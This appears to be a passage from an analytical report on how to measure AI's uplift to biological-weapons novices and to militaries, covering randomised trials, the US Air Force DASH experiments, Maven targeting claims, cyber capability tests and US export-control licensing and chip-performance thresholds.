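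The laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions. Seventy-seven had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet.

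The preregistered main endpoint was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five people without models (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people succeeded in the largest trial of its kind, so its main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

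The researchers had expected many more successes, and planned for rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's success rates. Their forecasts averaged 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, which was also far too high, especially for the group with models.

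Low success rates reduce a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the tool, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and the desired power, respectively. For the planned rates, with a one-sided 5 percent test and 90 percent power, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to what the trial had. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, at the success rate they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 percent. Detecting that increase with 80 percent power would take about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

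People with models did better on other measures in the same trial. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps within a task follow one another and an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so little statistical power. The models probably helped somewhat, and a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely.

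Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues all tested models from about the same period, so model quality is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their results. One reason may be that models often gave wrong answers on a DNA design task, as recorded in the laboratory logs, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study, and the participants, tasks and scores all differed. The contrast is a good reason not to treat a better plan as proof of better execution, but it doesn't show how large the gap between the two is.

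### Thresholds and interests

Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, covered all four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One planned with a model from the start, one planned with only the internet, and one planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The researchers would call the uplift "material" only if some measure of plan quality improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 percent of its scale, both for people who planned from scratch with the model and for people who revised with it.

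Only the radiological plans passed the test for uplift, although experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 68 percent of the radiological cases and 69 percent of the chemical ones. A model can evidently give expert instruction without much improving on what people manage with a search engine, so a frightening transcript does not show uplift without a control group for comparison.

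Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the apparent improvement on the second day may have come from four more hours of work. The rule guards against this by also requiring a gain when users start from scratch, but a model that greatly helped only one kind of user would then fail the test. Gupta and colleagues can therefore conclude that three of the four domains fell below their threshold, but not that the model gave no help in them.

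The model was apparently Amazon's own, since the researchers changed its training to reduce the radiological help. They report that the revised model stayed below the thresholds. A company that designs the test, sets the threshold and sells the product has an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Anthropic nevertheless published a result that led it to restrict its own product. Groups that work against biological threats may have the opposite bias, because alarming results support their case. SecureBio, one such group, co-wrote the study of computer-based tasks and built one of its main question sets.

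Hong and colleagues show how to limit such influence. They registered their main endpoint before the participants started, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and finished the analysis code before anyone revealed who had the models. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the trial, and a Forum representative sat on the advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They still had an interest in the result, but these protections gave them fewer ways to affect it.

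| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 main teams of 3 | Internet, with or without a 2023 model | Viability of a plan, 1 to 9 | −0.22 points, p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy of answers, 1 to 10 | +0.88 experts, +0.25 students, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet, with or without Claude Opus 4 | Score for a plan | 25% → 63% |
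| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet, with or without mid-2025 models | Three laboratory tasks completed | 6.6% → 5.2%, p = 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet, with or without mid-2025 models | Correct answers on a computer | About 5% → just over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 novices | Internet, or a model before its release | Expert ratings of a plan | Above the threshold in one domain of four |

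### Old results and new baselines

These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its planning trials had superseded RAND's null result because models had improved greatly since 2023. Two new models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, one of them four days before it ended. Hong and colleagues published six months later. By December 2026 the models they tested were well over a year old, so the trial can no longer settle how much a current model would add.

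The baseline also changes over time. A control group with no AI was realistic in 2023, but today someone without the newest model can use last year's, often for free. The newest model may therefore add much less help than a comparison with internet access alone suggests. Gupta and colleagues note that Meta's safety framework already includes existing AI in its baseline.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to Anthropic's results. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, at 1.53 times the control score, Sonnet 4 at 1.70 times and Opus 4 at 2.53 times. Opus 4 therefore reached about 1.65 times Sonnet 3.7's score, and Sonnet 4 about 1.1 times. As with chip licences, the right baseline depends on the question. Measuring the effect of AI altogether requires a comparison with the internet, while a decision on one more release requires a comparison with the best model already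 available. But the second comparison measures only what the new model adds, not whether it is harmless. A company could release a series of models that each add a tolerable amount of uplift, and the total could become intolerable without any release failing the test.

### From novices to armies

Much of this method applies directly to military uplift. An assessor can name the user and the task, give the control group the best realistic substitute, score the results blind and set a threshold in advance. Some military work is easier to measure than the biological tasks because success is common. An assessor using the formula above would need only about 60 people per group to detect a rise from 60 to 80 percent in correctly sorted drone footage, assuming they work separately.

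The results themselves don't transfer to militaries. A state has trained specialists, laboratories, secret data and years to work, whereas Gupta and colleagues' typical attacker was a lone amateur with $7,500. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects states to gain less in relative terms, because they can already do so much, but suggests that even a modest gain, combined with their resources, could matter more in absolute terms. A study that finds no gain, or a large one, for novices is therefore poor evidence that an army would gain the same.

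The existing trials offer only weak evidence about how much AI helps skilled users. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but neither gain was statistically significant, and only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but all their participants were near-beginners. Gupta and colleagues argue that including experts would inflate the measured uplift because experts already know so much. In a randomised trial it would not, because the experts in the control group know just as much, and subtracting the control group's results removes the effect of that knowledge. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a company's safety rules are not about experts. That is a good reason to exclude experts when testing against those rules, but a reason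 to include them when assessing military uplift, which concerns trained staff.

Randomisation is a harder obstacle. No outsider can give American chips to half of the PLA's brigades and withhold them from the rest. If the PLA gives its best units new tools first, a simple comparison of units with and without the tools will overstate the uplift. A military can run trials on its own staff, but when people work together the number of units matters more than the number of people. RAND had 36 people in its main teams but only 12 plans to compare. The general formula for a unit of m people is:

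effective number of people = m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how similar the results of people in the same unit are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, a battalion of 500 provides about as much information as ten unrelated soldiers. A convincing trial of battalions would need dozens of them.

Biosecurity tasks such as growing cell cultures also don't involve an opponent who adapts. Trials of these tasks can measure uplift against a fixed test, but measuring military advantage requires a test in which the other side can respond. The Amazon study comes closest to including an opponent, because experts estimated the chance that security forces would stop a plan. However, those estimates assumed that defenders wouldn't adapt to attackers with AI.

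Finally, all these trials tested the effect of a finished model, while the dispute over Nvidia is mostly about chips. Testing Chinese officers with and without a chatbot would show what the chatbot adds, but the officers would have some chatbot whether or not Washington approved another chip sale. A more relevant trial would compare the model that Chinese companies could build with the extra chips to the one they could build without them. The difference might be a few months of progress, and detecting it would require a much larger trial than detecting the difference between a chatbot and a search engine.

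## Can the gain on military tasks be measured directly?

Armed forces can compare their own staff's work with and without AI, and the United States has published several such comparisons. They bear more directly on military uplift than the biosecurity trials, because the participants are serving officers and the tasks are drawn from warfare. But they are much less rigorous. Most of the figures come from a service or agency reporting on software it sponsors, usually without a sample size or margin of error.

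### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They tested software for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In each experiment, several companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for one type of decision in a simulated battle. The Air Force office developing a new command network led the experiments, and the Air Force's research laboratory collected data on the participants.

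Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that includes the host squadron, reported the official results for DASH 1 in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and for DASH 3 in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. DASH 2 has an official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and a less flattering one from Major General Robert Claude, whose remarks appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

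| Experiment | Decision | People without the tools | With the tools, or by the tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | A seventh of the time, three times as many valid options, errors "on par" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on which target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, accuracy "on par" officially, some plans unworkable according to Claude |
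| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action (a plan that assigns forces, routes and support) | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |

DASH 1 had the clearest design. Battle managers worked through a scenario with only their usual tools, and then worked through similar scenarios with the new software. This measures both Y₀ and Y₁, but always in the same order, so some of the gain may come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software by giving half the crews the software first. Still, practice alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold cut in decision time.

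In DASH 2 the software wrote plans about 400 times as fast as people did. Claude said its mistakes were subtle, which makes them harder to catch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without taking proper account of the weather. An officer who knows the weapons therefore has to check the plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If each took a minute to check, checking them all would take five hours per problem. If the officer checked only the three most promising, the job would take a little over three minutes, compared with 16 minutes for people, so the gain would be about fivefold rather than 400-fold.

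The DASH 3 result, which looks the most impressive because quality doubled as well, compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. Picking the best tool after the results are in inflates its score. Suppose all seven tools produced valid plans 80 percent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the best-scoring tool would appear to produce valid plans about 89 percent of the time. This effect can't explain the whole 49-point gap, but it could explain part of it. Henley reports neither the number of plans scored nor whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

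Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment used unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data. The company behind the best tool reworked the briefing material by hand so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

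These conditions probably lowered the 48 percent baseline, since a staff drawn from all the services and planning with familiar data would presumably have done better. DASH 3 also left out most of the effects of weather, and organisers represented it by adding airfield closures or delays by hand. Weather caused the known error in DASH 2, so the 97 percent figure might fall if weather were fully included.

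The 97 percent figure also describes plans that software wrote, while uplift depends on the plans officers make with the software's help. One lieutenant in DASH 3 described some outputs as roughly 80 percent solutions that gave the crew a starting point, which suggests that people still had work to do. The baseline should arguably include conventional software too. Mathematicians have studied how to assign weapons to targets since the 1950s, and an ordinary optimisation program might have achieved much of the gain in speed without modern AI.

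The experiments continued in May 2026, when the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that they identified objects, matched weapons to them and wrote plans in sequence. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the tool let them do five or six. But the team had also had a week's practice by then, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. A further DASH in July again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives only favourable comments and no results. The results may have been disappointing, or just not ready. In the same release Ohlund spoke of "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios", which the earlier experiments had not done. Their published accounts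 mention no opposing team that could study how the software behaved and exploit it.

### Maven and the 2,000 staff

The best-known figure about military AI concerns targeting cells, the groups of staff who choose targets and assign weapons to them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The corps used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven displays satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets, and passes the chosen ones along for approval and attack.

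Probasco, a researcher at CSET, studied how the army developed Maven. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and observed one exercise, but deliberately published no details of the system's performance, so the ratio comes without a definition of "performance" or the measurements behind it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the 20-person result to 2022, while CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Repetition has made the ratio look better supported than it is, since CSIS is quoting Probasco.

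The comparison is also between an exercise and a war fought about two decades earlier. Satellites, networks and ordinary computers improved a great deal over that time, and the 18th Airborne Corps was not under fire during the exercise. The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of staff. Probasco counts about 20 people in the new cell, but for the old one counts the staff who supported it. If the larger figure includes people outside the room, the smaller one should include the contractors and agency analysts who keep Maven running. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven.

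Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, has claimed a much smaller saving. He said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news outlet that relays a report in *The Economist*. He may have had a broader task in mind than targeting, though a tenth is still very different from a hundredth. A large saving in staff is credible on either account, but its size is not known well enough to use in a calculation.

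A better test would give two similar cells the same exercise in the same year, one with Maven and one with its best conventional alternative. It could also show how much of the gain comes from AI. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled in 2026 that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. On those rough figures, software that only collected the data, but did so instantly, would make staff about 33 times as productive, while AI that only did the analysis instantly would make them about 3 percent more productive. Much of Maven's value may therefore come from a good shared database, which does not need advanced AI chips.

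Later figures have the same weakness. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency then running part of Maven, told a conference in May 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Whitworth was promoting his agency's own product and gave one favourable case. The army also wants units to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, which would give a cell of 20 people 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. The goal depends on the software usually being right, but in earlier tests Maven identified objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the corps's human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. The system has improved since, but faster staff work is a gain only if accuracy does not fall.

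### Evidence from the war in Iran

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Officials had given a similar baseline of fewer than 100 targets a day, according to a WIRED report that Hvylya relays. But *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, a Verge article that TechYes reposted, describes the first day as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If that is right, the United States struck more than 500 targets in a comparable period without Maven, and the increase was about twofold.

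Neither ratio isolates the software's effect, because the number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, how strong the air defences are, and how many targets planners have prepared beforehand. The same officials said that language models had raised Maven's capacity to 5,000 targets a day, but the number struck on the first day of the attack on Iran was closer to 1,000, even though Maven already included Anthropic's Claude. The 5,000 figure is probably the number of targets a staff could process, which is more than the forces could hit.

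A count of targets also includes targets chosen by mistake. On the first day, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, beside an Iranian naval compound, and killed at least 168 people. Van Roo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, reports an emerging view that the targeting data predated the building's conversion to a school. Nobody has publicly established whether AI contributed to the error. But if the data was out of date, processing it faster would not have prevented the error.

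Commanders' testimony has some value because they see the work first-hand. Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" in the war. That is decent evidence that units used the tool and liked it. But the number of aircraft saved depends on how many would have been lost without the tool, which no one observed.

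### What cyber tests measure

Governments have tested AI more systematically for offensive cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both give models practice systems to break into. In the simpler exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find hidden text that proves it got in. In a cyber range, it has to work through a long series of steps on a simulated company network. The score is the share of exercises the model completes, or how far it gets, within a fixed limit on time or computing.

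The British institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience, and newer models do better.

These tests are stronger than DASH in one respect, because a computer can check whether the model found the hidden text. But they measure what a model does alone, which is neither Y₁ nor Y₀. A skilled state operator can already do apprentice-level work, so a model that does it too adds no new ability, though it may save a lot of labour. Suppose operators spend 60 percent of their time on routine steps, and a model cuts that time to a sixth. A job that took 100 hours would then take 50, and the unit could do twice as many jobs, but none that were previously beyond its ability.

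A model's score can also understate what it adds to a skilled team. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 90 percent of the time will finish all ten in about 35 percent of attempts. An expert who steps in whenever the model gets stuck could raise that figure considerably, while a novice might not know what to do. But practice networks often have no defenders who notice an intrusion and respond, so a good score may overstate how well the model would do against a well-guarded target.

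In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the Chinese models behind on cyber tasks. The gap gives a rough idea of what a Chinese operator would gain from the better model, which is the question behind export controls. The comparison is an imperfect guide because models have changed a lot since then, and because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. A direct measurement would randomly assign experienced operators to work with or without a given model against live defenders, and record how long they took and how often the defenders caught them. Agencies that have run such trials have good reasons not to publish them.

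### Why a faster task may not win a battle

Jon Lindsay, a former US naval intelligence officer who studies military technology, argues in an essay from Georgia Tech (2026) that organisations matter more than technology to the success of such systems. In his view, the United States could use AI in Iran only because it had spent decades building the supporting staff, procedures and data systems. Maven's history supports his argument. The 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, and the experiment went badly. The corps needed about two more years of exercises, with programmers working alongside soldiers, to make it central to targeting. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. An army that bought the same software without such soldiers and developers would gain less.

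Data is often the first obstacle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined how AI could help with ammunition supply and with planning air sorties, and concluded that the main difficulty was getting the data, not writing the software. Units keep much of it in slides and in spreadsheets they designed themselves. Even good data has to reach the people who need it. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and a capable enemy would try to jam or destroy as many as it could.

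Speeding up one step also moves the delay to another step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units that find targets faster will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. American air operations still follow a 72-hour planning cycle, so saving 18 minutes on one plan may not get an aircraft off the ground any sooner.

Officers need rules and practice as well. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its people are comfortable with AI agents. Too much trust is also a danger. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, an Italian army major's critique of AI planning, warns against relying too heavily on numerical measures. Probasco has since written an essay on how AI may affect human judgement in the armed forces, which CSET's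 *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) announced. Heavy use of AI could even distort the measurement of uplift. If officers lose the ability to plan without software, Y₀ falls and the measured uplift rises, although the force is no stronger.

The opponent will look for weaknesses too. Lindsay recalls Igloo White, a computerised American system that gathered sensor data to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. Vietnamese decoys often fooled it. Image recognition is far better now, but so are decoys. An enemy who knows that a cell has about a minute per target can try to flood it with false targets.

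Chinese military writers have described many of the same problems in the PLA. In a 2024 study for CSET, Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles and found concerns about collecting and managing military data, protecting networks, and testing AI systems well enough to trust them. The PLA's newspaper has for years published complaints about the "five incapables", a slogan about commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Military writers may exaggerate such faults to win funding or encourage reform. If the complaints are broadly true, many PLA commanders have more to gain from software that drafts plans, because their baseline is lower, but they are also less likely to notice when a plan is subtly wrong.

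Most of the articles that Bresnick reviewed predate the spread of commercial language models, which have reduced some of these obstacles. A language model is already trained on a huge amount of public text. It can read slides and inconsistent spreadsheets, and could do much of the data preparation that the best DASH 3 team did by hand. Small teams built working DASH tools in two weeks, so the PLA could probably also build prototypes quickly from open-weight models.

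Building a prototype is easier than fielding a system that a military can use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that integrating models into classified systems took a lot of work and that the department could not simply switch on a replacement for Claude. The PLA would also have to provide its own secret recordings of American submarines, communications that survive jamming, and realistic exercises in which a junior officer is free to report that the software failed, because none of these come with a commercial model. Buying more American chips would help with very few of them.

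## How do export-control officials judge whether an item matters militarily?

Export-control officials usually have to decide on an item before anyone has measured how much it would help a foreign military. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods. Its officials judge an application mainly on what the item can do, who will receive it and how the buyer plans to use it. They seldom estimate military uplift, although one older legal procedure comes close to requiring it.

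### Testing the item and testing the user

BIS publishes a list of controlled goods that gives each item's classification number and the reasons for controlling it. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Exporting a listed item to certain countries requires a licence whoever the buyer is, so a chip for a Chinese insurance company needs one just as a chip for a missile laboratory does.

The military end-use rules depend on the user instead. They require a licence for many less sensitive goods if the exporter knows they are for a military end use or a military end user. Military end users include armed services, national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose work supports military end uses, such as developing, operating or repairing weapons. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware that such a use or user is highly probable, so they can't avoid the requirement by deliberately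 not asking.

Officials can also put a named organisation on the Entity List. Exports to it then require a licence, which BIS often refuses. A committee of several departments votes on these listings. Under the rules reproduced on CustomsMobile, an organisation that asks the committee to change its listing cannot appeal the decision, but a department that disagrees can take the dispute to more senior officials.

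Neither kind of test measures uplift. A PLA hospital is a military end user even if a faster chip would not improve Chinese targeting. An open-weight model from a commercial laboratory might help PLA staff a great deal, but their downloading it does not by itself make the laboratory a military end user.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on common control lists, has a more explicit test of military importance. Its members are supposed to list dual-use goods that are major or key elements in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. They also consider whether non-members can supply the item, whether export controls on it would work, and whether they can describe it objectively. The American list borrows heavily from Wassenaar's, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774—Sensitive List* notes that its item descriptions come directly from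 there. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new listing. The United States adopted 3A090 on its own.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation combines both approaches. It has a common list, based largely on Wassenaar and similar agreements, and a rule for unlisted goods that may be intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. When issuing licences, national authorities consider the intended use, the risk of diversion, their own security policy and, for some surveillance goods, human rights. None of these systems requires officials to compare what a military could do with and without the item.

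### From application to decision

An American exporter files an application naming the item, the quantity, every party to the sale and the intended use. An exporter who is unsure how to classify the item can ask BIS, which will answer within 14 days. Applicants for AI chips must also state the total processing performance of the shipment, according to the filing rules on CustomsMobile.

BIS then reviews the classification, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. It may also arrange a pre-licence check, in which officials confirm that the buyer exists and check whether the application describes it accurately. If the buyer or its government prevents this check, officials take that into account under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on licence processing.

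BIS can decide an application alone, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy have the right to review any application. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear weapons, and State on a wider range that includes missiles, terrorism and human rights. Each can recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. A department that recommends denial has to give reasons and cite the law behind them. If a department misses the deadline for its recommendation, the rules treat it as having no objection to BIS's decision.

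When departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 days |
| Departments' review | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
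| President | President | 5 days to appeal |

Together, these limits give officials 90 days to settle the application or refer it to the President. A case can take much longer because the 90 days exclude time spent on pre-licence checks, talks with other governments and negotiations over conditions.

Outsiders learn little from a licensing decision about how officials judged the item. A former chair of the Operating Committee writes on the website of the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that a company hears the decision but not the concerns each department raised. A refusal might rest on intelligence that the buyer works for the PLA, or on general caution. If the item was approved, Defense might have seen no military value in it or might have been outvoted.

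An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can add conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report. BIS grants licences "in reliance on representations the applicant made", and a false statement makes a licence void from the start. This rule gives exporters a strong reason to be honest about what they know, but it does much less to prevent a lie by a foreign buyer who has already received the goods.

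### How BIS rates an AI chip

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already count both, so in practice TPP is the published speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length.

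Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion operations a second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

Data sheets can mislead because Nvidia often quotes a doubled speed that the chip reaches only by skipping zeros. The export rules exclude that doubling. Using the H200's advertised 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second would give a TPP of 31,664, twice the correct figure.

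| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) set the current thresholds and divided entry 3A090 into two simpler parts. Part a covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, which includes the A100 and the H200. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, is high enough.

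Part b covers somewhat weaker chips. A chip falls under it if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It fell short of the first test on TPP and the second on density, so Nvidia could at first sell it to China without a licence.

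TPP is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it leaves out much of what decides a chip's military usefulness, most clearly memory bandwidth. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, yet it reads its memory faster (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35). With the 70-billion-parameter model from the headquarters example, rounded to 4 bits, an H20 could produce up to 114 tokens a second for a single user, against 95 for an H100. Officials eventually noticed this problem, and in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The government agreed to allow sales again that July.

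BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified its controls partly by China's defence modernisation. It covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the H800 under control.

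TPP also doesn't account for 64-bit speed, so the B300 rates more than twice as high as the H200 even though it could be much worse for a weapons designer. TPP doesn't measure software or the number of chips either. Seven H20s have a slightly higher combined TPP than one H200, but data has to pass between them. A fixed limit becomes outdated as ordinary products improve, as the supercomputer limits of the 1990s did.

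### The H200 rule of January 2026

For most of the time since 2022, BIS has reviewed applications to send chips like these to China under a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse unless there is a strong reason for an exception. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee. The fee may have economic or political purposes, but it does not reduce what a military could do with the chips.

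Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Both limits are just above the MI325X's figures and well below the B200's. BIS appears to have based them on the products that Trump had already agreed to sell, not on an estimate of what the PLA could do with a given amount of computing.

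Case-by-case review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. It also depends on promises and documents from the exporter, some of which officials can check much better than others.

| Condition | Source of the evidence | How well officials can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below both performance limits | Tests by an independent American laboratory, which may sample each batch | Well, before shipment |
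| Exports to China are at most half of what US customers have received of the same product | The exporter's shipment records | Well, by an audit |
| Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | The exporter's orders and production plans | Partly, because it depends on what factories would otherwise have made |
| No military user or use is involved | The exporter's confirmation, based largely on what the buyer discloses | Partly, with ownership records and intelligence |
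| Prohibited parties get no remote access | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of certain remote users | Poorly once the chips are in China |
| Cloud providers control who receives models trained on the chips | The provider's assurances | Very poorly, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |

The laboratory must be based in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. Its tests can reveal that a chip is faster than the exporter declared, which matters because the performance limits depend on accurate specifications, but they provide no information about the eventual user. BIS can therefore best check the conditions that have the least bearing on military use.

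The volume cap has a similar weakness because it depends on American demand, not on how many chips would change what China's military can do. Each product has its own cap, based on American customers' total purchases since the product came out, so the permitted quantity can only grow. BIS explains that it wants to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. That is a comparison of two countries' computing power, not of one military's performance with and without the chips.

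The rule covers trained models mainly when a company rents out the chips. Neither the company nor its customers may pass weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give the military remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. A cloud customer that published its weights would probably break this condition. A company that bought H200s only for its own research is not clearly subject to the condition, so it might still be free to publish its weights.

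### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

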